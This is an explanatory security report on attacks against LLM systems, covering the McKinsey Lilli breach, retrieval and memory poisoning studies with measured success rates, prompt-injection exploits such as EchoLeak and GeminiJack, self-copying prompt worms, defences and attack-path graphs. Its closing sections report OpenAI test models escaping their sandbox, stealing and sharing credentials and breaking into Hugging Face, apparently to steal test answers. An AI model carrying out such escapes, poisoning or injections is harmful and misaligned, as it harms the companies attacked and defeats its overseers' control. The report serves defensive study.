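In early 2026 a security start-up reported that it had bypassed all the user permissions in Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's AI platform, by attacking the underlying database. McKinsey had launched Lilli in 2023 for its more than 40,000 staff. A McKinsey executive told The Stack in 2025 that the firm had used OpenAI's embedding models to process all of its knowledge into vector stores.

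CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the start-up's AI agent got in on February 28 without any credentials.

1. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepts requests. Twenty-two of them didn't require a log-in.

2. One of the 22 saved users' searches to a database. Each request consisted of named fields. Lilli's programmers had handled the values in those fields safely, but the software copied the names directly into its database commands. An outsider could therefore add to the commands, a flaw called SQL injection.

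3. Error messages revealed how the commands were built. After 15 attempts, the database began to return live data.

4. The agent combined this with a missing permission check to read individual employees' search histories.

CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of tokens. CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and the names of 728,000 files. It also found 3.68 million document chunks from Lilli's RAG system, with the locations of their source files, and more than 266,000 vector stores at OpenAI. CodeWall does not make clear whether the agent could read the contents of those stores or only found a list of them.

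The database also held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that govern how the model answers, what it refuses and how it cites sources. CodeWall found 95 such configurations for 12 types of model. Because the agent could write to the database, an attacker with the same access could have edited the prompts to change the advice consultants received, without changing Lilli's code. CodeWall does not report changing any prompts.

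CodeWall notified McKinsey on March 1. According to CodeWall, McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day, took a development environment offline and removed the public documentation. CodeWall published its post on March 9. McKinsey replied two days later with *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), which confirmed the vulnerability and said the firm had fixed it within hours. It also said an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorization had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement doesn't mention internal messages, prompts or McKinsey's own research.

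In the Financial Times article *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey said that the firm stored the files separately from their names and that the files were "never at risk". That may be true of the files, but an index has its own copy of the text, so separate file storage did not protect their contents if CodeWall's agent could read the 3.68 million chunks.

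The flaw is not in dispute, but the evidence for CodeWall's figures is largely its own account. The commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) points out that CodeWall's post includes no screenshots or other proof, and doesn't distinguish between data the agent could have reached, data it opened and data it copied. The totals may be counts of database rows that the agent never read. CodeWall sells automated security testing, so it benefits from a dramatic account. Even so, Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) repeats the totals as fact, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* attributes them to CodeWall.

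Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, argued in The Stack that this wasn't really an AI vulnerability, because exposed documentation, missing log-ins and SQL injection are "Classic AppSec failures", or ordinary application security mistakes. He is right about how the agent got in. A better model or a prompt injection filter would have made no difference, and permission labels on the chunks would not have helped if the injected commands could read the records directly.

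The agent found something less ordinary inside, as Rai also pointed out. A thief who copies a conventional database learns what the company knows, but someone who can rewrite Lilli's prompts can also influence what McKinsey's consultants tell clients. A database can record every change to a prompt, and a company can compare the prompts in use with approved versions, so CodeWall's claim that such a change leaves no log trail is too strong. Neither CodeWall nor McKinsey has said whether Lilli had these controls.

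## Poisoned documents in a shared retrieval index

CodeWall's agent needed a software flaw to get write access to Lilli's database, but many retrieval systems accept text from outsiders by design. The example company's system does this when it indexes customers' tickets. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker adds or changes indexed documents so that chosen questions retrieve text that serves the attacker. The text may contain instructions, but a false statement can be enough. If the staff assistant retrieves a passage that lists the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's, an employee may pay the attacker even if the assistant uses no tools.

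### Two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) names two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the k passages the search returns for the target question. The generation condition is that the text, once in the context, makes the model give the attacker's answer.

The attack uses a separate part of the text for each condition. One part states the false answer in about 30 words of fluent prose. The researchers had GPT-4 write it, then checked that a model given only this text would repeat the answer. The other part helps the search find the text. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the expected question for this part, since repeating the question makes the text closely match it. An attacker with a copy of the embedding model can adjust the wording to make the match closer.

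In one set of tests, texts that combined the question with the false claim produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Texts with only the false claim filled about half the places in the search results and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts with only the question filled every place but succeeded only 3% of the time.

### A worked ranking

Many vector stores measure how close two texts are by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For embeddings a and b:

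cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If a question has the embedding (3, 4) and a passage has (4, 3), then a · b is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

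Suppose an employee asks the staff assistant for a supplier's bank details, and the search returns five passages (k = 5). The best genuine passages score 0.82, 0.79, 0.76, 0.71 and 0.68. An attacker has planted passages that repeat the question and score between 0.85 and 0.91. These scores are invented, but the last column shows the success rates that Zou and colleagues measured for the same numbers of planted passages.

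| Planted passages | Scores of the five results (planted ones in bold) | Success rate in the study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82, 0.79, 0.76, 0.71, 0.68 | Not applicable |
| One | **0.91**, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76, 0.71 | 48% |
| Three | **0.91**, **0.89**, **0.88**, 0.82, 0.79 | 84% |
| Five | **0.91**, **0.89**, **0.88**, **0.86**, **0.85** | 100% |

One planted passage could win almost half the time against four genuine ones because a genuine passage can be on the right topic without answering the question. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that for most questions in this collection, only one retrieved text contained the correct answer, so the planted passage usually had one real competitor.

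### From five planted texts to one

In their main experiment, Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions in three collections. The attacker knew the questions but could not read the collections or query the retriever or model.

| Collection | Genuine texts | Success rate with PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2.7 million | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 99% |
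| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8.8 million | 91% |

The size of a collection gives little protection, because the planted texts compete only with the few genuine ones closest to the question. The attack is also hard to notice, since only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions retrieved a planted text. The success rates are slightly too high because the researchers counted any reply containing the wrong answer as a success, even one that placed it "in an alternate universe". When people judged the replies on Natural Questions, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

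Adding texts that contain the correct answer protects an index much better than making the index larger. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions. The success rate fell to 11% when they added more texts with correct answers, and to 3% when they added even more. A stronger attack's success rate fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. An attacker should therefore find it harder to falsify a company's refund policy, which many documents repeat, than an account number that appears in one.

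An attacker may not be able to plant five texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question. One version presents the wrong answer as a recent update. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared this version with three other published attacks and their own. Their own attack names the correct answer and explains why readers should reject it. The attacker in their tests knew only the question, the correct answer and the desired wrong one, and could plant one passage of up to 100 words. The table gives the range of success rates across the same three collections for three of the attacks.

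| What the planted passage does | Mistral-7B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly instructs the model | 41–57% | 91–99% | 53–57% |
| Presents the wrong answer as an update | 70–85% | 80–91% | 69–91% |
| Names the correct answer and denies it | 86–94% | 62–77% | 31–44% |

Newer models were not reliably safer. Direct instructions worked 36–59% of the time on GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5.2. Any reply that contained the wrong answer counted as a successful attack, even if the model mentioned the planted claim only to reject it. This may inflate the rates for passages that discuss both answers.

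*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, in which another model judged whether the reply endorsed the wrong answer. The attacker could first ask the target system six questions to find out which sources it treated as reliable and where its replies acknowledged gaps. The attacker then planted one document that presented the wrong answer as a recent correction. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the attack worked 82% of the time on two collections and 40% on the third. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a similar attack that doesn't require questioning the target system.

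Several research groups have settled on the false update, in which a poisoned document presents its claim as newer information. Training a model to resist this is difficult because companies use RAG so that the model will prefer a current document to what it learned in training.

### Tests closer to a company's system

Most of these experiments used short texts and a single vector search. A company's software usually splits long documents into chunks, and it may pass the best candidates to a reranker, a second model that rescores each passage by reading it together with the question. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question remained in its best chunk. At the smallest chunk size, three earlier attacks kept a median of 30–34%. Rerankers reliably promoted chunks that kept at least 70%, which none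 of the three attacks did. An attack built to withstand splitting kept 81%, but its attacker had open models of the same type as the target's.

*Confundo* (2026) likewise objects that earlier attacks work only on documents too short to split into chunks. But the attacker chooses the document's length, and a 100-word support ticket may well fit in one chunk.

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested smaller, mostly technical collections. The attacker knew the embedding model, or a similar one, and planted two documents that had to appear together. In a collection of 67,941 posts about security, both documents reached the top five results in 19 of 50 attempts, but in none of the 50 when the search combined vectors with keywords. An attacker who optimised for both kinds of search succeeded in 20–44% of attempts, though against a sample of only 2,000 posts. In a collection of Wikipedia articles,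 every pair appeared whether or not the search used keywords, but the pairs also came up for harmless questions, which would make them easier to detect.

Thornton also used 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. Planted documents written for a different collection failed every time, while those written with the vendor's embedding model always ranked first or second. This shows that knowing the embedding model matters, but the three scenarios tested are too few to give a reliable success rate.

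Keyword search offers less protection against an attacker who copies the expected question. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), planted texts containing the full question always appeared in the results of one modern vector search. When the search combined keywords and vectors, two randomly chosen words from the question were enough to get planted texts retrieved for 39.5% of 162 long scientific queries. These figures measure only whether the planted texts were retrieved.

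Attack success rates measured on public facts may also understate the risk for private ones. A model may have learned who runs OpenAI in training, so it can discount a retrieved passage that contradicts this, but it will not have learned a supplier's bank account number.

### A public form and a privileged reader

Permission labels don't prevent poisoning, because they control who can read a passage, not who can influence its reader. The staff assistant is allowed to read customers' tickets, so a stranger who submits one through the public form can influence a privileged agent without having any permissions in the store. The form becomes more useful to an attacker with each additional assistant that shares the index.

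*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes an assistant that indexes a user's mail and adds relevant messages to the context. Anyone who knows the user's address can also put text in this index by sending an email. Aim Security, a security firm, exploited this in EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's mail and documents.

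In Aim's demonstration, an outsider sent an e-mail containing instructions. When Copilot retrieved the e-mail, the instructions made it find other data and put that data into a web request the attacker could observe. The user didn't have to click anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no attacks on customers. The title of a case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls it the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is fair if "real-world" refers to the product and not to victims.

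ShadowLeak, another 2025 demonstration, hid an instruction in an e-mail to misdirect ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers could have missed the theft.

GeminiJack was a flaw that affected an index shared by many users. Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found it in Google's Gemini Enterprise and, before that, in Vertex AI Search. A company chooses in advance which sources the assistant may search, such as Gmail, Docs and Calendar. Noma's researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, say the system then has lasting access to those sources for every user's queries.

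An attacker could hide instructions in a shared document, an e-mail or a calendar invitation. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* gives the example of an employee who asks to see the company's budgets. The search would retrieve the attacker's document along with the real ones, and the hidden instructions could then make the system send company data out.

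Noma reported the flaw to Google in August 2025 and published its findings on December 8, after working with Google on a fix. Noma called the flaw "an architectural weakness", according to SecurityWeek. Noma has a commercial reason to say so, but the description fits because the search, the permissions and the model could all work as intended and still let an outsider's text direct an employee's assistant.

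### Poisoned memory

Many agents save information from one session for use in later ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026) represents this with a simple formula:

M(t) = U(M(t−1), τ(t))

M(t) is the memory after session t, τ(t) is the record of that session, and U is the software's method for updating the memory. Before the next session, the software searches the memory for entries relevant to the new request. If the agent read a planted document during session t, the document is part of τ(t), and some of it may end up in memory. The attacker only has to get the agent to read one document or message, and needs no access to the memory itself.

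A poisoned document can cause harm long after the agent reads it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks designed to take effect in a later session, when the false memory left by the document may affect how the agent handles files or runs code. An investigator who examines only the later session's documents will find nothing wrong with them. The memory may also no longer record its source, so a stranger's claim looks like the agent's own note.

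It is less clear how often such attacks would work in practice. In MINJA, an attacker poisons an agent's memory just by sending it requests. Its developers reported that the agent stored the malicious entries more than 95% of the time and the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that the tests used largely idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises another early attack for requiring the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent.

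Some memory systems save only what seems important, but *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack that gets past this filter. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents that save and recall more do better on long tasks but are easier to poison, a trade-off that will be hard to avoid. The example company could let its staff assistant remember employees' preferences but nothing from tickets, though the assistant would then have to reread a long-running case each time.

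### Prompts that copy themselves

A planted text can spread by itself if it makes the model repeat it. The Morris II experiment demonstrated this in 2024 with e-mail assistants that used RAG.

1. An e-mail with a self-copying prompt arrives, and the recipient's assistant adds it to an index.

2. The recipient asks for help with another message, and the search retrieves the planted e-mail.

3. The model follows the prompt and includes a copy of it in the new message.

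4. The new message enters the next recipient's index, and the process can start again.

To keep spreading, the planted e-mail has to be retrieved and copied again in each new mailbox. Suppose, for illustration, that each affected user sends 50 messages to people with similar assistants. If the search retrieves the planted e-mail for 10% of those messages, and the model copies it in 30% of those cases, each affected user passes it on 50 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.5 times on average. It can then spread, at least until it starts reaching people who already have it. If the search retrieves it for only 5% of messages, the average is 0.75 and the spread dies out. A defence can therefore end the spread without stopping every copy.

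Later experiments moved beyond e-mail. *AgentWorm* (2026) points out that Morris II ran in a synthetic or narrow setting, and reports a prompt that spread through a production-scale collection of agents. The prompt used configuration files that the agents gave the same authority as their system prompts. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a prompt also used stored files, and crossed between different agent programs without any human action.

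If an agent loads a file every time it starts, text planted in that file doesn't have to satisfy the retrieval condition. This makes the file a more dependable place for an attacker to plant text than a vector store. But a company can protect a few configuration files much more easily than it can check millions of passages.

### Defences and their limits

The rates below are attack success rates unless labeled otherwise in the table. They come from Zhang and colleagues, Thornton, and Zhurekbay and colleagues, who each used different tests.

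| Defence | Attack it is meant to stop | Measured benefit | Known failure or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Unnatural wording tuned to the retriever | 64% to 63% | Misses fluent text; a strict setting rejects genuine documents |
| Keywords combined with vector search | Text tuned to the embedding model | Planted pairs retrieved: 38% to 0% | 20–44% after the attacker adapts |
| Grouping similar passages and removing suspect ones (TrustRAG) | Several similar planted texts | 88% to 4% | Much weaker against a single text |
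| Separate answers from isolated passages, then a vote (RobustRAG) | A minority of planted passages | 89% to 17% | Up to 44% in some tests; fewer correct answers |
| Comparison with the model's own knowledge (AstuteRAG) | False public facts | 92% to 9% on GPT-5.2 | 89% to 77% on Mistral-7B; little help with private facts |
| Source checks and limits on who may write | Untrusted text entering the index | Not measured in these studies | Staff time; a trusted author's account may be compromised |
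| Provenance labels | Outsiders' text reaching a powerful agent | Not measured in these studies | Wrong or missing labels; useful text may be left out |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text's wording. A perplexity filter should catch strings of odd words, but attackers now use language models to write their planted passages. Zou and colleagues found that a filter strict enough to catch most planted texts would also reject a large share of genuine ones. Other simple defenses worked little better. Removing exact duplicates did not change the attack's success rate, and rewording the user's question before the search reduced it only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five still left a 41% success rate on HotpotQA and gave the model ten times as much text to process.

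TrustRAG reduced CorruptRAG's success rate by very different amounts in two studies that used the same model (GPT-4o-mini), retriever and collection. When Zhang and colleagues planted five texts per question, the rate fell from 88% to 4%. When Zhurekbay and colleagues planted one, it fell only from 79% to 66%. The studies also scored replies differently, but the number of texts is the likelier explanation, because five similar passages form a group that the software can recognise, while a single text does not.

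Voting, by contrast, is weaker against several planted passages than against one. If the model answers from each of the five passages separately, three planted passages have a majority of the votes. Even one may be enough if only one genuine passage contains the answer. The highest remaining rates were on HotpotQA, perhaps because its questions require facts from several passages and the model never sees those passages together.

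Voting also lowers accuracy and requires extra model calls. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the Phantom attack had no effect on the undefended system, which answered 99% of questions correctly. With RobustRAG, the system answered 84% correctly, which gives a rough idea of how much the defence lowers accuracy when no attack is working.

Controls on writing act earlier, by keeping poisoned passages out of the index. The studies can't measure this benefit because they start with an attacker who can already write to the index. For the example company, a sensible first step is to remove the public assistant's write access. The company could also accept bank details only from an approved supplier file. It can't review every ticket by hand, but it could limit each set of results to one passage per customer. In the worked ranking, that limit would hold the attacker to the 48% row, unless they opened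 several accounts or used one of the stronger single-passage attacks.

A provenance label records who wrote a passage and how it reached the index. The indexing program must attach the label, and an agent that saves part of the passage to memory must save the label too. The application can then exclude outsiders' text from the context when the assistant has powerful tools. Showing the label to the model may help, but the model can ignore it, so designs such as CaMeL and FIDES enforce restrictions in the software around the model.

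The staff assistant has to read some text written by outsiders, such as Ms Okafor's ticket when it answers a question about her refund. The label can then limit the assistant's actions, so that it may summarise the ticket but needs an employee's approval for any payment or e-mail that follows.

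## Working out how far a compromise can spread

A company can work out in advance which of its systems an attacker could reach from a given starting point. For each system, it lists the others that the attacker could get to next. These lists form a graph, in which each system is a point, called a node, and links join the nodes. Each link has a direction, because an assistant may hold a key to a database without the database holding a key to the assistant.

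### Three kinds of link

The graph of an LLM system needs three kinds of link.

- Can sign in to: one component holds a working credential for another and uses it in its normal work, as the staff assistant does with the mailbox. An attacker who can only direct the assistant can still use this link, because the assistant does the signing in.
- Can read a secret for: one component contains a credential for another, often by accident. The example company's ticket archive has such a link to the cloud account. The attacker has to get the secret out before using it.
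- Can put text before: text in one component can enter another's context. The vector store has such a link to both assistants.

Text links are easy to overlook because they run in the opposite direction to permissions. The staff assistant has permission to read the store, so a permissions diagram has an arrow from the assistant to the store. But the text, with any instructions in it, travels from the store to the assistant. To find the text links, a company can add a link to each model from every source that the model may read.

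How far a compromise can spread also depends on the kind of access the attacker has. Someone who can only read the store can't plant a passage in it, so the table lists the access each link requires.

| From | To | Kind of link | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public assistant | Vector store | Sign-in | Control of the assistant's server |
| Vector store | Both assistants | Text | A planted passage |
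| Staff assistant | Vector store, mailbox, customer database, code repository, ticket archive | Sign-in | Influence over what the assistant does |
| Mailbox, customer database, code repository, ticket archive | Staff assistant | Text | A planted message or record |
| Ticket archive | Cloud account | Secret | Access to the archive and a way to send the key out |

### The calculation

1. Start with the set of everything the attacker controls.

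2. Go through the links. Wherever the attacker meets all the conditions of a link, add the system it leads to.

3. Repeat step 2 until a complete pass adds nothing.

If R(n) is the set after n passes, then:

R(n+1) = R(n) ∪ {every system with a link whose conditions R(n) meets}

The final set of systems is the attacker's reach. The calculation always ends, because every pass except the last adds at least one system and the company has a limited number of them. The order in which the links are checked doesn't affect the result, as long as gaining one system never makes the attacker lose another. A real intruder who sets off an alarm may well lose access, so the result may overstate the attacker's reach.

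The link to the cloud account works only if the staff assistant both reads the key in the old ticket and sends it out. A stranger who misdirects the assistant can make it open the ticket, which puts the key in the assistant's context, and the assistant can then send the key out with the mail tool. A program that checked only for an unbroken chain of links would count the cloud account as reached even if the assistant couldn't send anything out.

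Other attacks also need two things at once, such as a refresh token and its client secret, or the two engineers' tokens behind the malicious LiteLLM release. The two can come from unrelated places, such as a log file and a supplier's database. A reviewer who checks each place separately may find nothing alarming in either.

The calculation also assumes that every text link works, although neither retrieval nor the model's obedience is certain.

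### Running it on the example company

In the first run, the attacker controls the public assistant's server. In the second, the attacker has only filed a ticket, which the indexing program has copied into the store.

| Pass | From the public assistant's server | From a customer's ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Public assistant | One passage in the vector store |
| 1 | Vector store | Public assistant, staff assistant |
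| 2 | Staff assistant | Mailbox, customer database, code repository, ticket archive |
| 3 | Mailbox, customer database, code repository, ticket archive | Cloud account |
| 4 | Cloud account | Nothing new |
| 5 | Nothing new | |
| Reach | The other seven components | All eight components |

The customer can reach as much of the system as the intruder on the server can, and in one fewer pass, because the company's own software has already put the customer's text into the store.

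These eight systems are compromised to different degrees. The attacker has added one passage to the store and can influence what the public assistant tells other customers, but anyone with the cloud key can probably delete the company's backups. A count of compromised systems is therefore useful only if somebody also checks which systems it includes.

Suppose the security team draws the graph from permissions and known secrets, leaving out the text links. A calculation that starts at the public assistant's server adds the store and then stops, because the store can't sign in to anything. The customer has no account, so there is nothing to calculate for them.

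| Starting point | Permissions and secrets only | With text links |
|---|---|---|
| Public assistant's server | The vector store | The other seven |
| A customer's ticket | Nothing | All eight |
| An e-mail to the support team | Nothing | Seven |

The e-mail reaches everything except the public assistant. It can misdirect the staff assistant, but that assistant has read-only access to the store, so it can't plant anything there for the public assistant to find.

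Someone reviewing only access rights would therefore conclude that the ticket form is harmless, because no account in the ticket route has a permission that the company didn't give it.

### Identity snowball attacks

The method comes from work on ordinary office networks. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) described an intrusion that grows by collecting the identities of signed-in users, which they called an "identity snowball attack". When someone signs in to a machine, the machine keeps a ticket that lets it act for that person without asking for the password again. An intruder who takes over the machine can use the ticket on every other machine where that person is an administrator, then repeat the process with the tickets of other people signed in there.

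The researchers obtained one large organization's sign-in records for eight and a half days in March 2007. Their graph had 197,631 machines, plus user accounts and account groups, joined by about 4.5 million links. They picked 1,000 machines at random and calculated how far an intruder could get from each. From 981 of them, the intruder could take over more than 1,000 others.

This assumed that people keep signing in to the same machines. The researchers also tested a case that favoured the defender, in which each ticket disappeared immediately after sign-in and no sign-in happened twice. Even in that case, an intruder starting from a typical machine could take over more than 700 others within a day.

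The Heat-ray program then looked for a small set of links whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts, and proposed removing them. It learned from the administrator's answers which kinds of change were acceptable. After ten rounds, only 41 of 1,000 sampled machines could still lead to more than 1,000 others. This took less than three hours and required 1,745 changes, such as withdrawing administrator rights from very large groups and keeping powerful accounts off ordinary machines.

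Simpler rules did much worse than Heat-ray. Withdrawing rights from the groups that combined the most members with the most machines left more than 500 dangerous starting points. Limiting each powerful account to one machine left more than 770, and the two rules together left more than 240. These figures are calculations on one organization's graph and don't measure what happened to real intruders. But the comparison is fair, because each rule could make at least as many proposals of the same kind as Heat-ray had made.

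Security firms now sell continuous analysis of this kind as attack path management. It maps the routes that accounts, permissions and active sign-ins create, whether or not any software has a flaw. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) uses a graph with 24 million sign-in links to help analysts contain an intruder, and assumes an adversary who mainly abuses credentials. Text links are a newer concern, and a graph of sign-ins would not include the ticket route.

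### Choke points

A choke point is a node or link that many routes pass through, so removing it shrinks the attacker's reach far more than removing other nodes or links would. A company can find one by deleting a link, repeating the calculation and comparing the results.

In the example company, deleting the public assistant's permission to write to the store stops the first run at the store. The ticket still leads to all eight components, and an intruder on the public assistant's server can file one like anyone else, so this change alone achieves little against a patient attacker. Deleting the staff assistant's token for the code repository puts one system out of reach, and deleting its token for the archive puts two out of reach, because that also removes access to the cloud key.

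Deleting the text link from the store to the staff assistant has a much larger effect, because the ticket then leads only to the store and the public assistant. But the support mailbox also accepts text from strangers, and an e-mail would still lead to seven components. Vallabhaneni and colleagues warn that isolating a machine may likewise only make the intruder take another route. Both routes here pass through the staff assistant, so it is the real choke point. The company can hardly remove it, but it can restrict what the assistant is allowed to do after reading a stranger's text.

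### What the graph leaves out

A graph contains only the links that somebody knows about. Even the example company's table of eight components is incomplete. It omits the identity provider, through which an attacker could get into every system that staff sign in to. It lists nothing further that the cloud account can use, but that account contains the company's servers, and an assistant that runs on one of them keeps its credentials there. It also lists nothing for the mailbox, which receives password resets and login links like the ones Composio's attacker used.

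The secret in the archive would be the hardest link to find, because somebody would have to search old tickets for it. An employee may also have granted an outside tool access to mail without telling anyone, as happened at Vercel. Dunagan and colleagues drew on three data collection systems that had taken the organization several person-years of engineering. They studied only one organization because such data shows how to break into it, so any company that draws its own graph has to protect it.

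The calculation also leaves out software flaws, because the three kinds of link describe systems that work as intended. A company worried about a flaw in one component should run the calculation with that component as the starting point.

Some links are much less likely to work for an attacker than others. A valid password nearly always works, whereas a planted sentence may work once in two hundred attempts. Multiplying these probabilities along a route underestimates the risk if the attacker can retry, so a route with a tiny result may still matter. If a route has three links that each work 10% of the time, the chance of getting through all three at the first attempt is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If the attacker can try each link 20 times without losing progress, the chance of passing each one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, about 88%, and the chance of completing the route is about 68%.

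This calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts won't help if a link fails because the permission doesn't exist, and if a model always falls for the same trick, one success predicts the next. A company could run the calculation once with only the dependable links and once with all of them, and treat the difference between the results as the part that depends on how persistent the attacker is.

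A possible route may also remain unused for years. Dunagan and colleagues found that nearly every machine they sampled could start a very large intrusion, yet they knew of no identity snowball attack on the internal network of a large company. The reach is what an attacker could get to if every listed link worked, so it doesn't predict how far an actual attack will spread. An attacker also needs time to look for the links, and a human intruder's time is limited.

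### Thousands of attempts on Hugging Face

AI agents can search with much less effort, as an intrusion in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards turned off when the models escaped their test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face believes the models were trying to steal the answers to the test.

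Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported more than 17,000 recorded events. The summary of the company's later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), gives about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. Schneier (2026) reproduces that summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613, including 7,677 on July 11.

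The total includes the escape and setting up a base on another company's servers, so not all of these actions were aimed at Hugging Face. It also leaves out anything the investigators couldn't recover. Hugging Face gives no exact failure rate, but skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes it as saying that "most actions went nowhere". The rest were enough to find a route through several independent systems.

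The agents first ran their own code at Hugging Face by exploiting flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. After that, they relied heavily on credentials. OpenAI's technical report describes which credentials they found and what those gave them access to.

| Boundary | What the agents used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From the internet to the platform | 14 users' credentials, left in a public dataset | Accounts that could upload datasets |
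| From one server cluster to others | The secret of a shared connector | A list of about 54 destinations, and administrator-level access |
| From outside to the internal network | Credentials for the company's private network | An outside machine inside the network, past the protection around the source code |
| From the network to source control | A recovered authentication key | A change to a private repository, never merged |

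They also downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker (one of the programs that process datasets) to having administrator-level access on several clusters.

The connector was a choke point, and according to noze, Hugging Face had given it administrator rights by mistake. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* quotes the company describing the stolen credential as "cluster-admin everywhere". OpenAI confirms only that the agents gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster and created a privileged program in another. Both accounts can be true because the credential gave more access than the agents used. An investigator has to establish what the agents did, but an administrator deciding which permission to remove needs to know everything the credential allowed.

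Agents in separate test runs also shared what they found. One posted the 14 user credentials on an improvised message board, where agents in other runs could pick them up, and another did the same with a credential from Hugging Face's production systems. In the calculation, everything they found therefore belongs to one set. If a link required two things and one agent was missing one of them, another agent that had it could still use the link.

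In some of this activity, the agent was only finding out which links existed by trying them. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, as saying that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service as a dry run. A dry run tests whether the service would accept a request but doesn't carry it out.

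The agents were persistent, but some limits still held. One agent ran code on a Hugging Face worker and took the temporary credentials of the server the worker ran on. Those credentials let it read information about the server and the worker's own container, but the system refused its requests for a wider list and for stored secrets. Other agents got further because they found stronger credentials.

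The internal OpenAI research model that carried out most of the attack was an unusual intruder. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents, and it was running without the safeguards of a public product. An ordinary criminal's agent may give up sooner. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, repeated parts of the attack when its safeguards were reduced. The weaknesses were also ordinary, and Hugging Face says a capable human could have found them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise describes the attack's speed and autonomy as new but its techniques as old.

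The agents did much less damage than their access would have allowed. Hugging Face reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. It found no tampering with public models or published software. This is probably largely because of what the agents were looking for. An intruder who wanted to alter popular models would have tried other links.

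### Two other intrusions with AI agents

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against roughly thirty organizations and got into a small number of them. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude collected credentials and tried them on internal systems to find out which ones each credential would open. Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, so the operators still had to check its results.

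In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that works on cyber operations for the US government, entered some of Anthropic's business systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff had tried for a few days without success. Its agents then got in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours and read meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. The agents may have benefited from what the staff had already learned.

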